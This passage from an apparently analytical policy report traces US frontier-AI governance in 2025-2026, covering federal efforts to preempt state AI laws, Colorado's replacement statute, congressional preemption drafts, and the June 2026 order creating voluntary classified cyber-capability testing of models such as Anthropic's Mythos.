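The other argument is that existing federal regulations preempt the state laws, but it is hard to find a federal rule that those laws conflict with. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* compares the order with airline deregulation and the Clean Air Act, in which Congress displaced state rules on air fares and on emissions from new vehicles. The administration was seeking the same uniformity for AI through lawsuits, without such a statute.

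The broadband instruction covered "non-deployment" money, which states can spend on purposes other than building networks. The order directed Commerce to withhold it "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", which could be very little. Congress sets the conditions on federal grants, as an appeals court held against the first Trump administration in the sanctuary cities case. The Senate had also just voted down a similar condition, which did not prohibit withholding the money but made it harder to argue that Congress wanted states to lose it over their AI laws. The order also directed agencies to consider whether they could require states to promise not to enforce their AI laws in exchange for other grants.

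The threat did not stop states from legislating. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story from June, found no indication that the government had withheld any money. Legislators, including Republicans, had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year. The threat may have been weaker because states did not know which laws would count as onerous. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reviews the main federal attempts to override state laws up to late November but mentions neither a list from Commerce nor an FCC proceeding. If Commerce never published the list, the FCC's 90 days have not started.

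The FTC has the most inventive theory, which rests on the federal ban on deceptive business practices. Suppose a state law makes a developer change a model's output because it favours one group of job applicants over another. The theory is that if the original output was accurate, the state has forced the developer to give customers something false, and because the developer cannot obey both laws, federal law overrides state law. On 1 July 2026 the commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a statement along these lines, which said that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal scheme.

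The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, answered that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Judges are also free to disagree with a policy statement, which only announces how an agency reads a statute. The theory also assumes that the model's first answer is the true one, which is doubtful when the answer is a forecast of who will do a job well or repay a loan.

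In October the Justice Department merged the litigation task force into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, which focuses mainly on the misuse of advanced AI by foreign states and criminals. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* reports that the new task force took over the old one's staff and open matters, so the suit over Colorado's law continues.

### Colorado replaces its law

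Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covered any AI system, however simple, that played a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and insurance. It had little to do with frontier models as such. Developers and the companies using these systems had to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", which could include unintended differences in how a system treated protected groups. Companies using the systems also had to assess the systems' effects and notify the people affected. Uses meant to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination were exempt.

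Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI law on 9 April 2026, arguing that the law would violate the First Amendment by forcing it to change the output of its model Grok, and that Colorado was regulating conduct far outside its borders. The Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) calls this the administration's first move in court against a state's power to regulate AI.

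The Justice Department (2026) based its case on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, not on either of the order's two main arguments. It argued that the law pushed companies to take race and sex into account while excusing discrimination that favoured diversity. This choice had a procedural advantage, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the federal government a right to join equal protection cases that the attorney general certifies as important. It also made the suit a poor test of whether the president can get rid of state AI laws in general, because few laws on frontier safety mention race or sex.

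No judge has decided whether the Colorado law was constitutional. On 27 April a magistrate judge approved an agreement to suspend enforcement until after a ruling on an injunction that xAI had not yet requested. The state's attorney general did not oppose the agreement. On 14 May Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed a replacement law that had passed the state House by 57 votes to 6 and the Senate by 34 to 1.

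The new law drops the impact assessments and the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) explains what remains. From January 2027, companies must tell people when an automated system helps make an important decision about them. Anyone who gets a bad result is entitled to an explanation within 30 days. They can also correct wrong data and ask for a review by a person with the power to change the outcome. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $20,000 per violation.

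The White House could fairly claim that the one law its order named was gone within about five months. It is harder to say how much the order and the lawsuit contributed. Polis had wanted changes since he signed the original law, and KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026) lists five other leading Colorado Democrats who successfully pressed for a delay in 2025. One was Phil Weiser, the attorney general who would have to defend the law in court. Polis's working group published its replacement plan three weeks before xAI sued.

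However, two attempts to agree on amendments had failed in 2025, when there was no federal lawsuit. Mondaq's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, But The FTC Says That’s Not Enough* describes the 2026 negotiations as taking place amid federal pressure. That pressure probably helped the governor and industry get a result they already wanted, perhaps mainly by making the deadline feel more serious.

Repeal did not end the federal challenge. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that the FTC's proposed statement, published seven weeks later, still used the repealed act as its main example. Lawyers read the statement as suggesting that even the narrower replacement might be preempted. The agreement to suspend enforcement also covers the replacement, and xAI has until 28 days after Colorado finishes its detailed rules to ask for an injunction. The docket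 in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* showed no such request by mid-November, and its only entries since April concerned a lawyer's withdrawal. The lawsuit could therefore delay enforcement of the new law as well, even though the court has not ruled on the merits.

xAI has asked courts to block two other state AI laws, and judges refused both requests. In March 2026 a federal court declined to suspend a California law that makes developers disclose what data they train on, and xAI has appealed. The other law is Minnesota's ban on AI tools that produce fake nude images of real people. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that a judge refused a restraining order on 31 July and an injunction on 4 September, largely because xAI had waited almost three months to sue. The judge did not consider whether the ban was constitutional, and xAI has appealed. As of late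 November, no court appears to have ruled on whether existing federal law preempts state AI laws.

### A letter to Utah, and where Republicans split

In Utah the White House got its way without a lawsuit. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who had worked at Google, introduced HB 286, which would have required developers of the largest models to publish safety plans, report serious incidents to a state office within 15 days and, if children were likely to use their chatbots in large numbers, publish a plan to protect them. The bill would also have given employees who reported problems a right to sue.

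A Utah House committee approved the bill without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill then died in the Senate. The letter had no legal force, so it could work only by persuading Utah's Republicans to go along with a Republican president. The administration had promised to leave child safety laws alone, but the order's exemption for them applies only to the law that the administration would recommend to Congress, so it did not help the Utah bill, which combined child protection with duties on frontier developers.

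Opposing the White House on AI did not stop Fiefia from winning his Republican primary in June, when he beat a sitting state senator by 69.5% to 30.5%. Voters may have had other reasons for backing him. He also signed a letter from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states against a new proposal in Congress to freeze state AI laws.

The Republican division was mostly between federal and state officials. Trump, his advisers and Cruz wanted a single national policy, while many governors, attorneys general and state legislators wanted to keep their power to act. Blackburn sided with the states because Tennessee already had a law to protect. State Republicans could join Democrats without agreeing with them about the dangers of AI, since both had an interest in keeping AI within state jurisdiction. Democrats were not entirely united either, as Polis had supported the federal moratorium that his own attorney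 general opposed.

Neither Washington nor the industry could stop a state from regulating AI when its legislators and governor were both willing to do so. The Illinois legislature almost unanimously passed a bill that would require frontier developers to hire independent auditors to check whether they follow their own safety policies. Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI law even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, had asked him to veto it. The industry did best where a governor already shared its doubts, as in Colorado, or where the White House could appeal to party loyalty.

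States also have their own sources of advice on AI, so governors and legislators do not have to rely on the specialists in Washington. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found in *Regulating AI* that 31 states had set up committees to study AI and 18 had published reports. Those reports paid more attention to AI's benefits than its risks, so these advisers are not especially hostile to the industry.

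State attorneys general can act without any new AI law. In October 2026, eight of them filed coordinated suits against OpenAI in their own state courts under general laws against unfair and deceptive business practices. Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC* that they accuse the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing. Even a successful challenge to state AI laws would leave ordinary consumer protection law in place, and the main bill in Congress would expressly preserve such laws.

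### Preemption returns to Congress

The order included a plan to return to Congress, since only a statute could settle the matter. On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In it, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that conflicted with its approach, and to pass protections for children, intellectual property and free speech. EPIC called the framework light on protection. CCIA welcomed its emphasis on American leadership but warned that an overly restrictive law might be challenged in court.

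The industry's main argument was cost. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites the group's estimate that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion by 2035, nearly all of it from extra tax revenue as businesses adopt AI faster. That figure depends on CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity. The group also counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, 131 of which became law, though these totals cover every use of AI.

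On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years it would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on their use. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it paired preemption with federal duties for developers. Large developers would have had to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, defined as foreseeable risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could have brought penalties of up to $1 million a day.

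Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, the draft would displace California's law on training data and part of another on watermarks, and would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. State attorneys general could still enforce the new federal standards. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the draft turned the existing minimum into a maximum, because states could no longer respond to new dangers. The 203 state lawmakers warned that the technology industry would almost certainly use the freeze to get state measures struck down in court.

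The two sponsors responded with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. It applies only to frontier developers. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate companies that use AI, protect minors, set rules for their own purchases and enforce laws that apply to businesses generally. The clause would still have blocked most of what HB 286 proposed.

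On 19 November, after the midterm elections, Trahan published a summary of a revised version that calls for "floor preemption". A floor replaces only state rules that are weaker than the federal rule, while a ceiling replaces stronger ones too. If the federal deadline for reporting a serious incident were 30 days, for example, California's 15-day deadline would survive under a floor but not under a ceiling. The comparison would be harder if a state required faster reports than the federal law but less thorough audits, because somebody would have to decide whether the state's law was more protective overall.

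The change gives the states most of what they had asked for but takes away much of the bill's value to industry, because companies would get a national minimum but could still face different and stricter rules in each state. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not signed on to the new version and that Trahan might go ahead without him. The bill could therefore lose its Republican sponsor over preemption, even though both parties had accepted its safety duties.

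### The new Democratic majorities

The elections of 3 November gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027, along with six more governorships, for a total of 30. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined AI with data centres, and voters who worry about electricity prices or a nearby data centre do not necessarily support rules on frontier models.

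Democrats can now block any preemption bill, but passing their own law is much harder. Under the Senate's usual 60-vote rule they need at least four Republicans, and Trump can veto whatever passes. If every member votes, overriding a veto would take at least 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators in addition to all the Democrats. State laws will most likely stay in force in the near term because neither side can replace them. A bargain is possible, since Trump wants preemption and many members of both parties want safety duties, but a federal minimum that states could exceed would not give him the single national standard he asked for.

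Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes proposals ranging from independent audits to a ban on the release of superintelligence. The new members of Congress include Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws as a state legislator and now wants federal rules against catastrophic risks. Some of the people who made AI policy in the states while Congress was stalled are therefore now pursuing it at the federal level.

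Congress has not settled which committee would handle these bills. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming speaker, did not rule out a select panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee on AI, the form Congress chose for nuclear power in 1946. He lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer on 1 December, and Schumer has not said whether he supports the idea. Several committees can claim part of the subject, and their leaders have good reason to resist giving one body the exclusive control that the atomic energy committee had.

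## The return of federal model testing in 2026

In January 2025 the White House abolished compulsory reports from frontier developers, and the matter seemed settled. By May 2026, while Congress was still arguing over who should write rules for these developers, White House officials were drafting an order to give the government early access to the models themselves, but only from companies willing to provide it.

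### What Mythos could do

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it had decided not to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in a few weeks the company used the model to find thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw, in the widely used video program FFmpeg, had gone undetected for 16 years, although automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times. The model also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

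Companies have an interest in making their products sound powerful, but there was also outside evidence. Programmers responsible for the affected software had already fixed those flaws. The British government's AI Security Institute also tested the model, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

Anthropic gave access to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. They were to find and fix flaws before attackers got hold of a similar model. This meant a private company was deciding who could defend themselves first. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) cites press reports that the White House soon stopped Anthropic, on national security grounds, from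 giving more companies access. The White House did not look as closely at OpenAI's GPT-5.5, though tests by OpenAI and the British institute found it almost as capable. Kahn calls this an ad hoc licensing process for a single model.

The administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic. Earlier in the year it had labelled the company a supply chain risk because Anthropic wanted to keep the Pentagon from using its models in autonomous weapons or for domestic surveillance. By early May, the White House was preparing guidance that would let agencies get around the label and use the company's new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

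### Rival drafts

Officials at first considered going much further than the order Trump eventually signed. Axios cites a *New York Times* report that the White House was weighing a formal federal role in vetting all new models before release, and a working group of officials and technology executives to design it. Some officials preferred a system that would give the government first access to new models but no power to block them.

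On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared the plan to how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) quotes him as saying that companies should not release models that might create vulnerabilities until those models had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, then posted that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers". The Daily Signal's *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (2026) took this as a sign that an FDA-style system was unlikely. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of balancing innovation against safety, but described the government's own job as "maintaining safety".

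The Daily Signal's *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* reports that an earlier draft would have required that government officials get early access to models, and that some officials wanted to make review a condition of government contracts. The contract condition would have been easier to defend legally than the access requirement, since it concerned only what the government buys. Neither idea was in the draft that was ready to sign.

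Agencies also fought over who would run the tests. The Commerce Department wanted CAISI, its testing centre, to keep the lead, while the intelligence agencies wanted the job for themselves, according to a *Washington Post* account that Kahn cites. CAISI had the agreements with developers, but its staff did not necessarily have access to classified information or the intelligence agencies' knowledge of advanced hacking. Bessent, meanwhile, had been leading much of the response to Mythos. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a technology industry source who could not see what expertise the Treasury had in software security.

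### The signing that Trump called off

The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign the order on 21 May. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already on their way to Washington. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to do anything that would get in the way of America's lead over China.

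The leaked draft, printed in full in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, would have let developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Technology companies had pushed for 14 days. They also had questions about whether the arrangement would stop them from sharing a model with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests.

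David Sacks's part in the cancellation is fairly well documented. He had stepped down as Trump's AI and crypto adviser in late March but still attended briefings on the order that week, where he reportedly indicated he would not oppose it. He then called the president without telling White House staff. According to accounts based on *Politico*'s reporting, he warned that voluntary review could become licensing in practice and slow releases, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. On his podcast that month, he had accepted the concerns about Mythos as legitimate but argued that approval before release solved a problem that "didn't really exist", since companies were already withholding such models.

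The evidence about Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg is weaker. The *Washington Post* and Semafor, a news site, both reported that they had helped persuade the White House. Musk called the *Post*'s account false, according to *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (Pigman, 2026). He denied knowing what the order contained and said that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign it. Meta also said that Zuckerberg spoke with Trump afterwards. Axios places all three men's conversations with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, which does not establish the sequence of events. *Politico* also reported a more mundane explanation, that some of the chief executives could not attend and planned to send deputies.

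Semafor adds that the objectors succeeded by appealing to officials who wanted faster AI development, including some at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Hassett, who ran that council, had proposed drug-style approval for AI models only two weeks earlier. The industry was also divided. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured the voluntary system, and both were already sharing models with CAISI. Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had written to the president that week asking for compulsory tests.

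Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, argue that the draft order was about as mild as a serious response to the risk could be. Most of it directed the government to defend its own computers, and the part on testing expressly ruled out licensing. They infer that the real objection was to the government having any settled role. They also argue that officials would still get access to new models if the order were cancelled, but through private arrangements whose terms could change from case to case. The White House's treatment of Mythos supports that point.

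Frazier had an interest in the proposal because he had called for a similar testing period with Dean Ball, who had worked on the 2025 action plan. But he and Rozenshtein also describe its drawbacks. A developer that took part would release its models later than one that did not, and CAISI might be unable to keep up with 90-day reviews because companies had recently released six models in three months. The government would also help choose who got early access, which could favour some firms over others.

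### How the June order works

Trump signed the order in private on 2 June, 12 days after rejecting it. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, lists two notable changes from the May draft. The period of government access fell from 90 days to 30, and the secretary of commerce joined the list of officials to consult, where the draft had named only the director of NIST. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at the firm and former counsel to Vice President Vance, concluded that Sacks had won the delay but "lost the war". CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* describes the shorter period as a probable compromise. The industry did gain something from the delay, since 30 days was much closer to the 14 that companies had asked for than to the original 90.

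Section 3 of the order, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the testing system. It gave three bodies 60 days to design it: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in the Department of Homeland Security. The system works as follows:

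1. The agencies maintain a classified benchmark, meaning a secret set of tests, to measure a model's advanced cyber capabilities.
2. The director of the NSA determines the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", after consulting CISA, the president's science adviser, the national cyber director and Defense Department officials.
3. A developer with a model in progress can ask the government whether it qualifies.
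4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The terms must protect the developer's secrets and intellectual property.
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure, such as banks, hospitals and power companies.

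The 30 days are counted back from a model's release to trusted partners, although many news reports described them as a period before public release. Public release comes later, and the text does not specify how long the partners have the model first. The public could therefore wait well over 30 days for a model if its developer followed every step. This sequence closely resembles what Anthropic had done with Mythos, except that the government now gets access first and helps choose the partners.

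The section does not give the government power to delay or stop a release if the tests go badly. It also states, in wording carried over from the May draft, that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This bar limits only how officials can read this section of the order, and a later provision preserves agencies' existing statutory powers. A future president could also remove the bar by signing a new order, as Sacks feared.

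Critics objected to the voluntary design for opposite reasons. Senator Bernie Sanders complained that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans" (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). Adam Thierer, who had opposed Biden's reporting duty, called voluntarism a fiction and expected officials to use such an open-ended order to gain control over other aspects of AI, possibly including content. Both objections are plausible, because companies can refuse to take part, but those that depend on government contracts or export licences may not feel free to.

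The rest of the order mostly concerns defence against hackers. The Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies would coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. CISA was to issue binding instructions for civilian federal systems and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order provided no new money, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

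### The two orders compared

The 2023 order required developers to report on their largest training runs, but the June 2026 order invites them to hand over a model for testing.

| | The 2023 order | The June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Compulsory reports under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary, with an explicit bar on licensing |
| Trigger | More than 10^26 training operations (10^23 for mainly biological models), or a very large computing cluster | Cyber capabilities above a threshold set by the NSA |
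| Information obtained | Training plans, protection of weights and results of the company's own safety tests | Access to the model for up to 30 days |
| Lead agency | Commerce | Treasury, NSA and CISA, with Commerce consulted |
| Publicity | Public thresholds, confidential answers | Classified benchmark, unpublished framework |

Because the trigger changed, the two orders would cover different models. Suppose a developer used only 5 × 10^25 operations to train a model that could find software flaws as well as Mythos does. It would have fallen below the 2023 threshold but could qualify under the 2026 order. A model trained with 10^27 operations that was dangerously good at biology but mediocre at hacking would have exceeded the 2023 threshold, but the 2026 order would not cover it. CAISI might still test that model under its own agreements.

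Testing for a dangerous ability is more direct than counting operations, but it can't start until there is a model to test. The 2023 reporting duty applied to planned training runs, so the government could have learned about a project months before anyone knew what the model could do. Companies could also work out for themselves whether they had crossed 10^26 operations. With a classified benchmark, they depend on the government for the answer, and outside researchers have no way to argue that the threshold is too high or too low.

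CAISI's voluntary testing agreements with developers are the closest forerunner of the 2026 system. The June order extended that practice and put other agencies in charge of it, but participation is still voluntary. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. It also notes that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers, a concern Republicans had raised about Biden's reporting requirement.

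### A binding directive ten days later

On 12 June the Commerce Department used a much stronger power, issuing an export control directive that suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that these were the same underlying model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public that week with safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a limited group. The directive applied to foreign nationals both inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone.

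Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and find software vulnerabilities. The company called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that Commerce had lifted the controls by 1 July, still without explaining them.

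This was the first known use of export law to restrict a particular frontier model. *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Broadband Breakfast, called it the most significant American step yet to limit access to advanced AI. The restriction also went much further than Biden's reporting requirement, which the same administration had abolished as too burdensome.

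The directive weakens the claim that federal testing was purely voluntary. Developers deciding whether to submit their next model now knew that the government could restrict it after release, at short notice and with little explanation. An early review might reduce that risk, which gave companies a reason to take part that the June order doesn't mention.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the testing framework by the 1 August deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a White House official confirmed this on 3 August and announced a meeting with industry for the next day, but gave no details of the framework's contents. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the tests as measuring how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The framework was finished weeks after AI agents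 had broken into the systems of real companies.

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The White House had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to publish the details. *Politico*'s sources said the framework would cover only American developers' most advanced products. If so, it would not cover foreign models, including the Chinese ones that officials often cite as the reason for moving quickly.

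Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published hacking test would let developers train their models to pass it and might show attackers what to look for. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* also defends the secrecy, arguing that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, so the framework's practical value is the head start it gives the government on new offensive and defensive abilities. These arguments justify keeping the test questions secret, but they are less convincing as reasons to withhold the rest of the framework, such as how long a review takes, how the government chooses trusted partners and what happens when a developer disagrees with the government.

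Secrecy also affects competition. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had read the framework, while developers of open-source models had been largely left out. Those developers especially need to know the rules in advance, because they cannot recall a model after publishing its weights. A coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework.

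The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The previous week, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its new Astra model for review and called the process "productive". But neither companies nor the government have to publish results or say who took part, so one company's announcement reveals little about how widely developers use the system. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a review has ever changed a release. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House asking it to release the framework.

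By early December the White House had apparently neither published the framework nor changed the June order, although the government had reached an accord with company heads in September. On 6 October Anthropic reorganised its own early-access system, announcing three levels of access to its models' cyber abilities and moving the Glasswing partners into one of them. Security teams apply for the level that suits their work, and Anthropic's notice mentions no government role in selecting them.

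### One president, different agencies

A change of party explains why Trump revoked Biden's order, but not why he wanted to test frontier models 16 months later. New information better explains much of that shift. Officials had discussed the danger in general terms before Mythos identified specific flaws in software that banks and government agencies were using. The action plan had recommended federal testing for such risks in July 2025, so the idea was already available when the need for it became obvious.

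The size of this reversal depends on what it is compared with. Scientific American described the June order as a fundamental shift from the administration's hands-off approach. The Congressional Research Service saw broad continuity because the government still relied on voluntary tests and existing powers. Since the January 2025 revocation, the administration had come to believe that the government needed early knowledge of frontier models, but it still would not require developers to report to it.

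Trump rejected a 90-day window after hearing objections from people he trusted, then accepted a 30-day one. New information does not explain the 12-day delay between the cancelled signing and the real one, since nobody announced a major change in what Mythos could do and the text barely changed. A former adviser with no official position could at least briefly stop an order that several agencies had spent weeks negotiating.

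Responsibility for the system also moved away from Commerce. Biden's order gave Commerce the reporting system, and the 2025 action plan kept testing there, with CAISI working alongside agencies with national security expertise. The June order made the Treasury, the NSA and CISA responsible for the new system and gave Commerce only a consultative role. In Baumgartner and Jones's terms, this was a change of venue, and it accompanied a narrower image of the problem. Biden's order treated frontier models as a possible source of several kinds of catastrophe, while the June order treats them mainly as a cybersecurity matter, which makes the NSA an obvious choice to judge them.

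But the move was incomplete, because CAISI kept its agreements with developers and Commerce took the strongest action of the year before the classified benchmark was due. The NSA can now designate which models are covered but cannot restrict them, and Commerce has shown that it can restrict a model the NSA has never designated.

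## Whether the reversals show that no policy monopoly existed

In January 2025 President Trump ended compulsory reports from frontier developers, and in June 2026 he invited the same developers to let the government test their models. Changes this sharp suggest that no settled group of experts was in charge. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Frontier AI policy in the United States ran mainly through executive action.
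2. Presidents reversed that action abruptly and along party lines.
3. A stable expert monopoly would have prevented or softened such reversals.
4. So no such monopoly governed the field.

If the premises are true, the conclusion follows. All three need qualifying, though some of the qualifications make a monopoly look even less likely.

### How much policy came from the executive branch

Congress left most federal AI policy to the president. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. One of them would have required developers of advanced AI to report incidents and accept outside audits. The same week, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) linked the lack of consensus in Congress to Trump's continuing opposition to regulation.

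Trump also signed a voluntary accord that month with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as relying largely on measures such as safety assessments by internal and external auditors. After the November elections, National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reported that the executive branch had largely made federal AI policy over the previous two years.

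The main objection is that much policy came from elsewhere. K&L Gates' *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026) argued in May that expectations of AI companies were already hardening through agencies, government purchasing, technical standards and state law. Jackson (2025), in *Developing or Using Artificial Intelligence?*, pointed out that the 99 senators who voted against a moratorium on state AI laws ensured that different jurisdictions would keep regulating AI differently. Developers subject to California's SB 53 must publish their safety frameworks regardless of who is president.

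This objection does little to show that a monopoly existed. Agencies and purchasing officers are part of the executive branch, so a president can redirect them, as Trump did when he replaced Biden's rules on how agencies use AI. State legislatures are independent of the president, but when several of them write their own rules for frontier models, nobody has exclusive jurisdiction. Company practice is a more serious exception, because a few firms could in principle keep control of their models while presidents changed the rules.

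Export controls look more like the work of a small, closed group. They survived the change of party, and officials decide on licences out of public view. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, though none had shipped by then. The figures became public only in November, when the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licensing records.

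But experts do not necessarily control the decisions that officials make in private. The administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Outsiders did not defer to the Commerce Department either. By late November the Republican speaker of the House and the Democratic leader both wanted chip restrictions in the annual defence bill. The controls lasted, but who could buy the chips depended on the president.

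### How partisan the reversals were

The January 2025 revocation fits the claim about party lines well. The Republican platform had promised it, and a Republican president carried it out on his first day in office, 15 months after a Democrat signed the order.

Jacobson and colleagues suggest why an issue that once had bipartisan support might later divide the parties. In the state debates they studied, mild measures such as transparency requirements could win votes from both sides, partly because some Democrats saw them as a first step and some Republicans saw them as a small burden. Stronger measures were more likely to split legislators by party. Biden's confidential reporting duty was fairly mild, so on this pattern it should have drawn support from both parties. It became partisan anyway, perhaps because he imposed it under a defence statute and without a vote in Congress.

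The 2026 turn is harder to describe as partisan, since the same president was in office before and after. Support for rules on frontier models is also bipartisan in Congress. Crowell & Moring found members of both parties backing bills that would require frontier developers to set up a framework for managing risks. In November 2026, House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which soon had more than two dozen members. The caucus plans to help write legislation.

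More accurately, then, policy changed abruptly twice, once with a change of party and once without. The second change further weakens the case for a monopoly, because many of the same people stayed in office in 2026 and changed what they wanted from developers, whereas a change of party at least brings in new officials with different allies. The discovery of what Mythos could do explains much of that change, but not why a former adviser could stop a finished order with a phone call.

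Another objection is that a monopoly should soften reversals, and much of Biden's policy did survive in some form. But most of what survived had a legal basis outside the 2023 order, so it would probably have survived whoever controlled the field. The testing institute is the exception, but its new director lost the job after four days in 2026, which would be surprising if the institute were the central office of a monopoly.

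### What a monopoly would have done

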